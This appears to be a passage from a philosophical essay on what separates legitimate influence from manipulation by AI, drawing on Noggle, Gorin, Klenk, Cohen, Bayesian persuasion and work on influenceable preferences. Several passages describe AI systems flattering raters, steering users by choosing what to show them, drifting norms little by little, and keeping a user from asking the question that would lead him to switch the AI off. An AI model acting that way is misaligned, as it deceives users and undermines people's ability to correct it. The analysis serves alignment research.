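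The second rule lets people decide which influences to accept, but asking for consent is itself an influence, especially if the AI can choose the wording, the timing and the reasons it gives. If asking also required consent, the AI would need permission to ask, then permission to ask for that permission, and so on forever. To avoid this regress, the rule must allow at least one influence on grounds other than consent, so consent cannot be the whole standard.

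A proceduralist can accept the second alternative. Honesty and disclosure would govern the first request, and consent would cover the methods that followed. The AI might tell a user what it proposes to do, why, and how to stop it, then wait for an answer. A ban on self-authorisation would also prevent it from using any method to win consent to that same method. A companion app could not use guilt to get a user to permit guilt trips. It also could not use flattery to get that permission, because every permission would have to trace back to a plain request.

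In ordinary life, people roughly follow shared rules about how they may influence each other. Breakey appeals to an "implied agreement" between people who argue with each other, which a persuader breaks by using strategies the other person has no reason to expect. Nobody asks formal permission before offering an opinion at dinner, because everyone there knows the custom. Doctors and medical ethicists also work without a complete theory of consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is far less agreement about which influences are manipulative than about whether manipulation invalidates consent.

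This reply assumes that people can refuse a plain request, as they usually can when a doctor or a friend asks. But an AI that could argue almost anyone into almost anything could get consent to nearly any method by honest argument alone. Its request would then be as hard to resist as the method it was asking to use, and the regress would have no safe stopping point.

### Influence that survives disclosure

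The third rule draws on *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), which defines manipulation as hidden influence that subverts another person's decision-making power. On this account, manipulators exploit weaknesses in how a person decides, and they can do so without instilling any false belief.

In one of their examples, when Uber drivers tried to stop work, the app showed them messages such as one telling them they were $10 away from making $330. The figure may have been accurate, in which case a rule against falsehood would permit the message, but Uber was exploiting people's preoccupation with reaching goals, even arbitrary ones, to keep them driving longer.

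Breakey proposes a "sunlight test" for such practices. An influence fails if it can work only without the other person's understanding and consent. The selective answer about the tram fails because a sensible voter would stay at even odds if the AI announced that it was giving five of the ten facts in favour and withholding all ten against. Uber's message might also be less effective if Uber explained why the app had chosen that target.

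Philosophers disagree about why hidden influence is wrong. *Online Manipulation* holds that it undermines autonomy, and *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* calls this a deeper harm than any economic loss. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies that someone can manipulate a person who remains fully autonomous, and that only empirical testing could show that online manipulation reduces autonomy. A proceduralist need not take a side, because an AI can use the sunlight test to check whether an influence depends on concealment without proving that concealment makes anyone less autonomous.

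A more serious objection is that some manipulation is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager nagging a parent for a new phone. The parent knows what the teenager wants, which counts against some philosophers' suggestion that manipulators at least hide their intentions. Nagging works because it makes refusal tiring, so full disclosure would make no difference.

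A proceduralist has several objections to the companion app's guilt trip, even though it looks like another open influence. If the software feels no loneliness, its claim that it will be alone all night is misleading. If developers chose the message because it keeps people online, telling the user this would probably weaken its effect. The user had also said he was going to bed, so the extra pressure conflicts with Carlsmith's condition that people be free not to take part.

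A more careful developer could remove the first two faults. The app might tell the user that it earns more when people stay longer, then remind him, truthfully, that he promised to stay until eleven and has left early four nights running. He would understand exactly what the app was doing and still feel guilty. The only remaining objection is that the app interferes with his freedom to leave. A rule that it must let people go once they say goodbye would protect him without any theory of guilt, though it would need an exception for messages such as a reminder that the oven is on. The rule would do less for a user who never says goodbye because he has learned to dread the reproach.

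### When honest argument wrongs the listener

Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* that rational persuasion, usually treated as the innocent alternative to manipulation, can also be wrong, in the sense that it needs a stronger reason to justify it. They count an act as rational persuasion if the persuader changes someone's attitude only by giving reasons, the other person changes it because they recognise those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. The reasons must be real facts that count in favour of the attitude, and the persuader must state them explicitly, which rules out hints and subliminal images.

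Mitchell and Douglas then list five features that make other kinds of influence wrong. An influence may interfere with someone's autonomy, lead them into a mistake, treat them as less than an equal, harm them, or come from someone who lacks the standing to influence them in that way. They argue that rational persuasion can have each of these features. If they are right, an AI could not justify what it said just by showing that it had offered only reasons.

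Mitchell and Douglas discuss a politician who talks about jobs, but not his support for gay rights, in a neighbourhood hit by recession. He talks about gay rights to a gay and lesbian lobbying group, but omits his planned cuts to AIDS research. The philosopher Claudia Mills, who devised the example, finds this acceptable because no speech can cover everything. Mitchell and Douglas object that he chooses topics to win votes, even when his audience cares just as much about what he omits.

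In another case, Daphne knows that a shop is closed and wants Charles to believe it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that today is a weekday, and that none of the regular customers he has spoken to mentioned a closure. Every statement is true and would normally be good evidence.

A proceduralist can agree that both speakers act wrongly, because their methods depend on concealment. The politician would lose votes if he announced what he was leaving out and why, and Daphne could not admit that she had seen the shop closed. These cases refute the idea that giving reasons is always enough, but not a standard that also requires speakers to be frank about which reasons they have withheld.

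The case about standing is different, because the persuader may be entirely open. Bertha has just discovered that she is pregnant and wants time to think about whether to continue the pregnancy. Alice, an acquaintance with a firm opinion and some good arguments, presses them on Bertha uninvited. Mitchell and Douglas think this may be wrong even if Alice is honest, because the decision is personal, Bertha has not had time to consider it, and the two women are not close. A proceduralist could treat this as a failure of consent, but the consent rule would have to be more or less strict depending on the subject, the timing and the relationship.

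That flexibility matters for the restaurant owner. A strict rule would forbid the AI to tell her about the rent, since she asked only for help polishing her plan and would rather not know. But her request gave the AI a role in the project, and the rent is a problem with the plan itself. She has also not yet spent her savings, so she can still act on the warning. The AI therefore has much better standing than Alice, and a sensible procedural standard lets it speak. It would have less reason to press the point again once she had heard the figures and decided to go ahead.

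Procedural rules have more difficulty accounting for harm. Suppose Bertha had asked for Alice's advice, and Alice's honest and open arguments had led Bertha to a choice she would have rejected if she had thought for longer. The proceduralist has to say that Alice did no wrong, however badly things turned out. This is plausible between friends, since people are entitled to ask for advice and follow it unwisely. It is less plausible for an AI that knows, from many earlier conversations, that a certain sound argument regularly leads people in Bertha's position to decisions they regret. The AI could disclose that record along with the argument, but if people still chose badly, only a standard concerned with their good would require it to stop.

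Mitchell and Douglas define persuasion by the speaker's intentions, and they leave open whether software, which may have none, can wrong people by influencing them. A rule for an AI can avoid this question if it is based on what controls the AI's choice of reasons. For example, an AI whose operator supports a tram might show a voter certain facts about it. If the AI would have shown different facts had the operator opposed the tram, even with the same evidence, then something other than the evidence determined its choice. Engineers could test for that without deciding whether the system intends anything.

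### An honest advocate for either side

The three rules appear to permit the AI that can argue almost anyone into either side of the inheritance question. Its premises are true, it says which side it is on, and it has the listener's consent if he agreed to the debate. But it has not told him that it could have been just as convincing on the other side. Suppose it persuades people 95% of the time, whichever side is right. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.95, or 1, so the fact that it convinced him is no evidence about which side is right. The individual premises may still be informative, but the AI selected them, as it selected the five facts about the tram. Proceduralists can therefore require it to disclose how often it has persuaded people of each side.

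The listener may understand all this and change his mind anyway. Passing the sunlight test is then misleading, because the test catches only influences that depend on being hidden. An influence powerful enough to work in the open will pass, and the harder it is to resist, the more easily it will do so. One could also require that the listener approve of the influence on reflection, but that would add a standard of endorsement to the procedural one.

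Courts limit the advantage of having a skilled advocate by giving each side one. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests something similar for art and propaganda. He sees a little brainwashing in all art, but thinks it matters whether there is a "fair fight", in which others can reply and the audience can walk away. He imagines an AI that helps each person resist an overpowering artist. An AI discussing inheritance could likewise make the best case both for and against abolishing it, so that the listener's conclusion wouldn't depend on which side the AI took.

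Treating both sides of a question equally can mislead people when the evidence favours one side. Mitchell and Douglas describe an experiment by van der Linden and colleagues in which people saw a petition disputing human-caused climate change, apparently signed by 31,000 scientists, and lowered their estimates of the scientific consensus. When the researchers also told people that 97% of climate experts accept human-caused climate change, the two messages cancelled out, although the second was much stronger evidence. An AI that argued both sides of such a question as skilfully as it could would leave people less well informed than one that reported the balance of evidence.

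The order of the arguments can matter too, though not in the tram calculation, where the odds multiply to the same result in any sequence. *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful* describes someone choosing between two diets, each backed by factual and scientific arguments. He cannot judge which arguments are stronger, so his choice may depend on which side he hears first. An AI could try to correct for this if it knew how strong each side's case was. But the inheritance dispute is partly about how much family loyalty should count against equal opportunity, and the evidence doesn't settle that. Even if the AI gave both cases in full and disclosed everything about its methods, the listener's answer might still depend on which case it presented first.

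## Tests that rest on a theory of rational agency

A listener who decides about inheritance according to which side he heard first has made a mistake, because the order of two arguments does not affect how strong they are. We can recognize the mistake without having any opinion about inheritance or about what makes his life go well. Procedural rules miss it because they cover only the speaker's conduct. Many philosophers therefore define manipulation using a theory of rational agency, an account of how people form beliefs, feelings and intentions well. An AI that relied on such a theory would have to distinguish good reasoning from bad, but it could stay neutral about what people should live for.

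Whether such a test works depends on how much its theory of rational agency has to include. People who agree on little else accept the same logic and arithmetic, but they agree much less about which feelings suit which situations.

### Influence that bypasses reason

The simplest account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reason. Its best example is a subliminal message that makes people in a cinema buy a cola without thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that such messages work this well, but if one did, almost everyone would readily call it manipulation.

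Most manipulators need their targets to think. Jongepier and Klenk's paradigm case, in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), is Iago, who convinces Shakespeare's Othello that his wife is unfaithful by planting a handkerchief for him to find. Othello draws the inference himself. Moti Gorin, in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, a working draft, describes a researcher who recruits terminally ill patients to test a drug with serious side effects. The researcher truthfully tells them that patients live twice as long on it as on their present drug, but doesn't mention that this means two months instead of one. His plan works only because the patients can see longer life as a reason to join.

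A looser definition, which counts any nonrational influence on a decision as manipulation even when the person also deliberates, would cover too much. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body can move a smoker who learns nothing new from them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not consider them obviously manipulative. Cohen extends the objection to language. "Go on, do as you said!" can be a command, a plea or a taunt, and the hearer has to tell which from the way the speaker says it. If that counts as bypassing reason, all speech would be manipulation under this definition.

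A defender could answer that feelings are often part of reasoning, since fear may help a smoker take seriously a risk he already knew about. This is plausible, but the defender then needs a way to tell fitting fear from unfitting fear, which is close to the question the definition was supposed to settle.

### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and that a manipulator tries to make someone's mental states fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it does not suit the situation. Attention falls short if a person dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Iago causes several such failures, including Othello's false belief and baseless jealousy. Noggle can also explain why some emotional influence is innocent. In a passage Cohen quotes, he asks whether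 the speaker is trying to improve or degrade the other person's position as a decision-maker. By that test, showing smokers frightening pictures is acceptable if they fear lung disease too little.

Noggle applies the speaker's own ideals, so whether something is manipulation, like whether it is a lie, depends on what the speaker believes. Jongepier and Klenk point out that this saves him from identifying objective norms for emotions. But it also excuses sincere people with bad standards. A preacher who fills children with terror of hell, and who thinks terror is the right response, does not manipulate them on this version. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, require the mental state to be faulty in fact. On their version, the preacher manipulates the children only if terror is actually the wrong response, which depends on the truth about hell. An AI could follow Noggle's version using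 its own views, but any error in those views would affect everyone it talked to.

Pressure is the hardest case for this account. A friend who threatens to sulk gives you a real reason to give in, and you may see the situation accurately. In 2025 Noggle replied that manipulative pressure works through akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. The target gives in for immediate relief, although he knows that holding out would be better. Trickery and pressure would then both work by getting people to make mistakes.

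Cohen doubts this because people sometimes give in to pressure without making a mistake. In one of his examples, a couple are still discussing whether to go camping when one of them asks the children who wants to go. The children cheer, and the reluctant parent correctly concludes that a camping trip is now better than disappointing them. In another example, a beggar follows a family until they enter a shop that sells expensive chocolates, and only then asks the father for money in front of his children. The father, who often gives to charity, gives willingly and in line with his own values, though he wouldn't have stopped in the street a minute earlier.

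Noggle could deny that these cases are manipulation, though that would depart somewhat from ordinary usage. This is a small problem for a boundary norm in the beggar's case, because the father has little to complain about. The reluctant parent has a better complaint, because the couple were supposed to decide together and the other parent changed the options before they had finished. A norm could forbid that directly, as interference in a shared decision, without finding any fault in the reluctant parent's reasoning.

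### Guilt that someone deserves

On Noggle's account, whether an act is manipulative sometimes depends on morality. He agrees with the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulative when that person is doing something clearly immoral.

Suppose a woman asks each of her two brothers, "How can you do this to Mum?" One is emptying their mother's bank account and the other is moving to a different city for a job. She may use the same tone with both and want equally badly to stop them. On Noggle's account she manipulates only the brother who is moving, because his guilt would be misplaced. Deciding whether guilt is misplaced takes a judgement about what children owe their parents, which nothing about how the brothers reason can settle. That judgement is easy when the child is stealing, but people who argue about eating meat or leaving a religion disagree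 about what is wrong as deeply as they disagree about the good life.

An AI might try to avoid taking sides by using the listener's own moral beliefs. If the thief already thinks it wrong to steal from his mother, a reminder brings his feelings into line with his beliefs, whatever the AI thinks about theft. This would work in many everyday cases, but it fails when the listener's moral beliefs are mistaken or missing. By this standard, the AI could legitimately make a woman feel guilty about leaving home if her parents had taught her that she must never leave, and a swindler without a conscience could object to any reproach.

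Cohen thinks that a person can "rub it in" manipulatively even when the other person has done wrong and deserves to feel guilty. He notes that societies have norms about who may rebuke whom, over what, and in what language. If he is right, an AI needs to judge whether it has the standing to reproach someone, as well as what that person has done.

### Failing to track reasons

Gorin looks for the fault in how the speaker relates to reasons, so the listener's state of mind may be in perfect order. According to Cohen, he defines manipulation as deliberate, non-coercive influence that meets at least one of four conditions:

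- The speaker believes that the listener lacks sufficient reason to do what the speaker wants.
- The speaker believes that the listener has sufficient reason, but that reason is not what motivates the speaker.
- The listener's good reason does motivate the speaker, who nevertheless gets the listener to act for some other reason.
- The speaker uses a means of influence that does not reliably track reasons, such as background music.

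The best example for this account is someone who plans to tell an enormous lie in two months and prepares for it by giving the listener sensible advice and sound arguments until then. Each conversation improves the listener's beliefs, so by Noggle's ideals nothing is wrong until the lie itself. Gorin counts the honest conversations as manipulation too, because the adviser gives good reasons only to earn trust. An AI would be doing the same if it answered accurately only so that people would believe it later about something that mattered more to it.

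The conditions also cover a lot of innocent behaviour. Cohen mentions a friendly pat on the shoulder for a colleague having a hard day, which does not track reasons but manipulates nobody. He also describes two people on a failed date who fill the silence by explaining abstract ideas to each other. Neither takes much care over the arguments, and both go home with some badly supported beliefs, but they were co-operating to get through an awkward evening and neither manipulated the other.

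Ulterior motives are harder to judge. In another of Cohen's examples, David truthfully tells Dina that she would meet useful people at a party, but his real aim is to get her to bring her friend. Cohen thinks this is innocent if Dina asked David whether she should go, but manipulative if David approached her knowing that she was attracted to him. David's argument and motive are the same in both cases. Cohen concludes that readers must understand manipulation before they can tell which of Gorin's conditions to apply.

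The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that "reasons" can refer to several things. A person may have a reason in light of his own beliefs, a reason of self-interest or a moral reason, and these can conflict. An AI that persuades a rich man to give away his fortune may be helping him respond to moral reasons while leading him away from reasons of self-interest. Someone has to specify which kind of reason matters before the account gives an answer.

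### Manipulation without intention

Most accounts require a manipulator to intend something, which makes them hard to apply to software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever most increase some behaviour, such as time spent on a platform. The algorithm may end up with messages that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

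Michael Klenk holds that a manipulator is negligent because he uses a method of influence without regard for whether it reveals reasons to the other person. As Jongepier and Klenk explain, he chooses the method for how well it gets people to do what he wants. This account covers nagging as well as Iago's deceptions, but not robbery, because a robber needs his victim to appreciate that a gun is a good reason to hand over a wallet. It also covers the algorithm, which kept messages because of their test results. Engineers could ask whether the system would have kept a message that held people's attention equally well but told them nothing. If so, the system was selecting for effect alone.

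A chatbot trained on users' approval is a less clear case. People approve of both clear explanations and flattery, so the training favours both. Klenk's test would show how far the chatbot's manner depends on something other than revealing reasons, but it might not classify each reply as manipulative or not manipulative.

Jongepier and Klenk acknowledge that the account may stray too far from what people ordinarily mean by manipulation, and that it is unclear what to say where nobody has a duty of care, as with the pat on the shoulder. They also acknowledge that something may have to be capable of care before it can be negligent, in which case an algorithm could not manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests tracing the fault back to designers who took too little care to prevent manipulative behaviour. That seems right for a company that could have read its app's messages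 before release.

One of Cohen's examples suggests that a careful speaker can manipulate too. Michael has excellent advice for Rachel, that she should give up looking for a job and take a master's degree. He plans to do the same, but he knows that she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he recommends the degree in a flat voice to keep her from guessing his plan. Cohen calls this manipulation. Yet Michael cares a lot about whether Rachel sees the reason for taking the degree, and he flattens his voice so that her compulsion won't prevent her from seeing it. On Klenk's account, he probably isn't manipulating her. That verdict is defensible, because an AI that softened its tone so that a defensive user could take in a correction would be doing something similar.

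Klenk's account still depends on what counts as revealing a reason. When a friend sounds hurt that you are leaving, her voice reveals a feeling that may be a good reason to stay. When a companion app uses the same words, it reveals such a reason only if software can be hurt or you owe it your company. Klenk doesn't need to appeal to the manipulator's intentions, but still needs some view of which feelings deserve a response.

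### Treating a person as a mechanism

Cohen's own theory, published in 2025, starts from the failure of these definitions. He argues that manipulation is a cluster concept, with no set of conditions that every instance must meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks the metaphor of operating a person like a machine, which he calls "mechanification", holds the cluster together. The metaphor fits better when the influencer intends to work on someone in this way, gets into the person's head, exploits psychological vulnerabilities, or hides what is going on. It also fits better when the effects are unwanted or the influence is unlike what people would expect in the circumstances. Influences therefore range from clearly manipulative to clearly not manipulative, with no sharp boundary.

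This explains why the beggar seems manipulative even though the father makes no mistake: the beggar has studied exactly when such a man will pay. It also explains why some deception does not seem manipulative. Cohen imagines a grumpy man who wants to avoid a conversation, so he tells a passer-by that he doesn't know the way to the market. The man causes a false belief but takes no interest in how the passer-by's mind works.

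Cohen's account is hard to use as a boundary norm mainly because he does not think manipulation is even typically bad. He counts as manipulation many of the small techniques people use to calm one another's insecurities and get past awkward moments. An AI that could identify manipulation in his sense would still need to know which instances to avoid. The list of features also brings back earlier questions. For example, trust can be a vulnerability or a healthy disposition, and an AI cannot tell which it is exploiting without some idea of how much trust is reasonable.

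### A prosecutor and a perfectly rational judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, 2011) describes a case in which someone steers a listener who reasons flawlessly. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, and she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She initially puts the probability of guilt at 30%. The prosecutor can choose any investigation, but he must tell her in advance how it works and report the result truthfully.

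A perfectly accurate investigation would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor instead chooses one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and that also points to guilt for three in seven of the innocent. When it points to guilt, the judge calculates

P(guilty | result) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5,

and she convicts. Out of 100 defendants, the result points to guilt for all 30 of the guilty and for 30 of the 70 innocent, so she convicts 60.

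The prosecutor cannot do better than this. The judge's probability of guilt, averaged over all possible results, must equal the 30% she started with, so a result that raises it to 50% can occur at most 60% of the time. The investigation does not make the judge's verdicts more accurate. Without it she would have acquitted everyone and been right about the 70 innocent defendants, and with it she is still right about 70, of whom 30 are guilty and 40 are innocent.

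Disclosure does not help the judge, because the prosecutor has already disclosed everything. He withheld no findings, unlike the AI that selected facts about the tram. The judge knows that half the people she convicts are innocent, but she cannot do better with the evidence she has.

The accounts of manipulation disagree about whether the prosecutor has manipulated the judge. He hasn't bypassed her reason, and the result supports exactly 50% confidence, so Noggle's account gives little reason to call this manipulation. Gorin's and Klenk's accounts give more reason, because he chose the investigation for the convictions it would produce and not for what it would reveal. Massimo Renzo, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thinks that a manipulator uses other people's capacity for practical reasoning for his own ends. That describes the prosecutor well, since his plan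 would be less reliable with a judge who reasoned badly. But Renzo also requires the manipulator to make the target respond less adequately to her reasons. The judge does as well as she would have without the prosecutor, though worse than she could have with a better investigation.

Whether the prosecutor wrongs the judge therefore depends on whether he owed her that better investigation. A public prosecutor plausibly does, because courts rely on him to look for the truth. A car dealer who decides which of his cars to send for inspection may owe his customers much less, even if the same mathematics describes how he steers them. This difference comes from their roles, so a theory of rational agency does not explain it. Such a theory also draws attention away from the clearest victims, the 30 innocent people whom the judge would otherwise have acquitted. An AI that researches questions for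 a user is closer to the prosecutor than to the dealer. If it chooses what to look up based on the answer it wants the user to reach, it can steer him without exploiting any weakness in his thinking.

### How modest the theory can be

Defenders of this approach can reply that an AI doesn't need a complete theory of reasons, since a modest account of agency covers the worst cases and is far less contested than any account of the good. On Gorin's description, which he considers fairly uncontroversial, the rational capacities enable people to revise their beliefs by basic logic, weigh options by their own values, adjust those values in light of new information, and act on their judgement of what they have most reason to do. People with very different ways of life could accept this list. A rule against poisoning people similarly depends on some physiology, and nobody thinks it imposes a way of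 life.

Even this modest theory rules out a lot. Gorin discusses someone who wants to miss a play and gets his companion to turn back by triggering her compulsion to check the stove. We can see what is wrong with this without judging whether the play is worth seeing, because she had decided to go and the compulsion defeated her decision. Cohen is otherwise critical of such standards, but he grants that some are relatively clear and that causing akrasia (acting against one's better judgment) or a phobia falls short of them.

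The same description of the rational capacities leaves out other cases of manipulation, as Gorin himself argues. Jacques is convinced that without God life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the best available arguments against God's existence. After long reflection, Jacques accepts them and kills himself. By the modest standard, he has reasoned well. To say that James subverted his reason, we would have to claim that Jacques was wrong to think a godless life not worth living, which is a claim about what is good. Gorin avoids that claim by blaming James's motives instead. But then a sincere atheist who used the same arguments and foresaw the same result might not count as manipulating Jacques.

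A modest theory of agency is more convincing as a list of things an AI must not do than as a complete account of manipulation. An AI could refuse to trigger compulsions or exploit a known error in reasoning about probability even if its developers still disagreed about Jacques. The rule about compulsions needs only the distinction between what a person has decided and what makes her do otherwise, which people already draw when they talk about addiction. It can therefore be applied despite some critics' doubts that even the idea of an agent is clear enough for such rules.

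### Verdicts on the four cases

These accounts all permit the AI to tell the restaurant owner about her rent. The news corrects a false belief, and the AI mentions it because it is a reason to reconsider. Unlike the procedural standard, the accounts reach this result without stretching her consent. They also limit how the AI may tell her. If it exaggerated the danger to make sure she listened, Noggle would object that her fear exceeded the risk. The AI can estimate the risk of a business plan from the figures, so it needs no controversial view about emotions.

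The voter who hears eight facts in favour of the tram ends up more confident than the AI knows he should be. On Noggle's account, the AI manipulates him if it intended that result. Klenk would object if the AI chose the facts for their effect. But on Noggle's account, an AI that left out the opposing facts because it sincerely thought them misleading would not be manipulating him, since by its own standards it would be improving his beliefs. The procedural rule about what a listener can reasonably expect protects the voter better in this case.

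In the companion app case, the procedural rules had trouble with the careful developer's frank and truthful reminder that the user had promised to stay. A theory of agency can supply grounds for condemning it. Klenk can condemn the reminder if the app uses it because it lengthens conversations. Noggle can condemn it if the user owes the app nothing, though that requires a view about whether a promise to software binds anyone. His account of akrasia avoids that question. The user has said that he is going to bed, and if he still thinks he should sleep but stays because the guilt is unpleasant, he is acting against his own judgement, and the app has exploited that failure whatever he owes it. This argument doesn't cover a user who has come to believe sincerely that he ought to stay.

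The AI that can argue either side of the inheritance question may leave its listener's rational capacities intact. If he becomes certain because he forgets how easily it could have convinced him of the opposite, he has misjudged the evidence, and the AI should correct him. If he allows for the AI's ability to persuade him either way, he is in much the same position as the judge. Gorin and Klenk would object to an AI that argues for whichever side someone assigns it, because the strength of the reasons does not determine what it says.

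An AI could meet the objection by arguing only for the side it believed the reasons supported. But it would persuade people just as reliably, and they would now all move in the same direction. To pick a side on inheritance, it would also have to decide how to weigh family loyalty against equal opportunity.

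## Tests that rest on what a person would endorse or what is good for them

An AI that reasons flawlessly about inheritance must still decide how much family loyalty matters. Perhaps a test of manipulation cannot avoid questions about what matters either. On this view, an AI can tell guidance from manipulation only by judging whether an influence serves what people really want or what is good for them, which requires a good grasp of human values. A boundary norm therefore could not replace value alignment, the project of giving an AI goals that fit human values, because an AI would need most of that alignment before it could follow the norm.

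In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains why questions of value are hard to avoid here. People's goals are partly unsettled, and even a plain fact can change them, so an AI that talks to people cannot leave their goals entirely unchanged. People tend to call such a change counsel if they like it and manipulation if they don't. A commenter on the post describes non-manipulation as "nearly alignment-complete", or roughly as hard as alignment itself.

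Byrnes considers two ways for an AI to use human values as its test. The AI could compare an influence with what the person would conclude after ideal reflection, or learn to judge interactions as people do. He has doubts about both, as he does about every definition of manipulation he reviews.

### What a person would conclude on ideal reflection

Under the test of idealised endorsement, an AI counsels a person if it moves her towards the conclusions she would reach with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking, and manipulates her if it moves her away from them. The AI may therefore correct her mistakes without asking first. It may not lie to her, even if she would never find out, because she would have reached the truth on reflection. The test also appears to rely on her values rather than those of the AI's developers.

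Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" (2004) applies a similar idea to everyone at once. It would have an AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, group it with other proposals that treat one set of preferences as correct. They point out that someone has to make a moral choice about which set that is.

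Byrnes asks whether ideal reflection has a definite result. A person with infinite time might go mad, and then someone would have to choose a different stopping point. Even if there were a definite result, we might not like it, and he wonders what fraction of people would reach true beliefs through reflection. An AI that acted on people's ideal conclusions might also refuse correction from those people as they are now. He says he has not thought much about these questions and has no idea how to train such an abstract motive into the brain-like AI he studies.

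A comment on his post contains a small model of how reflection could fail to settle a question. An AI has a list of experiences that would change how much someone cares about cats relative to dogs. The first moves her by 1/2, the next by 1/4, the next by 1/8 and so on, so early experiences count for more. Suppose there are four, two favouring each animal. If the cats come first, she ends up at

1/2 + 1/4 − 1/8 − 1/16 = 9/16

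towards cats, and if the dogs come first she ends up 9/16 towards dogs. She has had the same four experiences in either case, so neither of these future selves is better informed than the other.

The commenter describes a possible remedy, which he attributes with low confidence to the theory team at the Alignment Research Center. The AI would consider all the future selves that its possible actions could produce, and take an action only if those selves approved of it on the whole. If every order of the experiences is equally likely, the selves spread out evenly around the woman's present view, so the AI can do little to push her either way. An irresistible advertisement for paperclips would also fail this test, because most of her future selves would never have seen it and would be appalled when an honest AI told them what sort of world it led to.

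But someone still has to decide how much each future self counts. Suppose one powerful experience would move her a full unit towards cats and nothing would move her towards dogs. If the future self who has the experience and the one who never has it count equally, she moves half a unit towards cats. Other weights give other answers, and her present values may not determine which weights to use.

Even where reflection has a definite result, the test doesn't cover how the AI brings a person to it. Suppose a man would decide, if he thought about it properly, to make peace with his sister. An AI that nagged him every night until he phoned her would pass the test, because it would be moving him towards that decision. A defender can reply that the man should also judge the methods on reflection, and that he might accept one reminder but not 30. This is sensible, but the AI must now predict what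 he would think of each method, and there may be no more of a definite answer about nagging than about cats.

### Learning to judge as people do

Under the other proposal, the AI would learn people's overall sense of which interactions are good and bad, including the views of the person it was talking to, and would keep to the good ones without using a definition of manipulation. Juries do something similar when they decide whether a person behaved reasonably. Byrnes expects anyone who works on large language models to see this proposal as the obvious solution.

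Unlike a defendant in court, the AI is constantly in conversation with the people whose judgement it relies on. Byrnes imagines an AI that wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible and also wants to respect their norms. If it had only the first motive, it might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. That would violate present norms, but even without intending or noticing it, the AI could slowly reach a similar outcome through actions that are each acceptable at the time and make people a little readier to accept the next.

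Small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a companion app gets 5% pushier with each yearly update, and users always tolerate an increase of that size. After 30 updates the app is more than four times as pushy as the original (1.05³⁰ ≈ 4.3), although no update drew a complaint. Byrnes is unsure how serious the problem is, since an AI that cared about norms might notice the pattern and oppose it.

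One commenter thinks that instructions would keep the drift within tolerable limits. In his example, an AI is fond of pink ponies, and its user has told it to report anything he might consider manipulative. The AI therefore admits that it keeps describing possible futures in ways that make ponies look wonderful, and he can tell it to stop. Another commenter, looking at the situation from outside, expects severe manipulation, even though the version of himself inside it would not agree. A capable enough AI could keep him from ever asking the question that would make him switch it off. Disclosure can give the user a chance to object, but it cannot restore his earlier standards once they have changed.

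Developers could instead fix the standard at what people thought before the AI began talking to them. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie starts out attached to unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. A society that fixed its standards this way would also keep its prejudices.

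### Why approval afterwards cannot be the test

Carroll and colleagues use a simple model to show how much depends on when a person gives his verdict. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and by his present preferences each one an AI shows him scores −100. But the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and by his new preferences each one scores +100. If doing nothing scores zero, the scores for showing him three theories are:

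- by his initial preferences, −100 − 100 − 100 = −300
- by his preferences at each moment, −100 + 100 + 100 = +100
- by his final preferences, 100 + 100 + 100 = +300

An AI that maximised Bob's final approval would therefore convert him, even if it could act only once. Carroll and colleagues call this standard a "carte blanche" for influence. They see a similar standard in the common practice of training chatbots on human raters' approval. Because the raters judge finished answers, this training can reward flattery, an authoritative tone or the omission of awkward facts.

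For this reason, Byrnes thinks people should ideally judge an influence in advance. A commenter on his post gives heroin as an example. Many people refuse to try it even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they do not accept that change in their wants as legitimate.

Judgments made in advance can also be wrong. Another commenter points out that some people who freely agree to therapy or coaching later feel the therapist or coach manipulated them. Such regret is usually better evidence than later approval, because a manipulator has much more reason to produce approval than regret.

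Carroll and colleagues also propose a standard that avoids choosing between earlier and later selves. The AI may follow a course of action only if every version of the person who could result would rate it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. This protects Bob, because his present self objects to the conspiracy theories. It would also block many improvements, since any one version can veto them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

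### Lewis's conditioners and unfinished people

C. S. Lewis feared a future in which a few people, whom he called the conditioners, choose what their descendants will value. Their success would mean "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men". Nobody's existing values could serve as the standard in that future. The conditioners know how to produce a conscience and must decide which kind. Lewis argues that their own sense of duty cannot guide them, because they are also deciding whether to keep it: "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." He expected them to fall back on their own pleasure.

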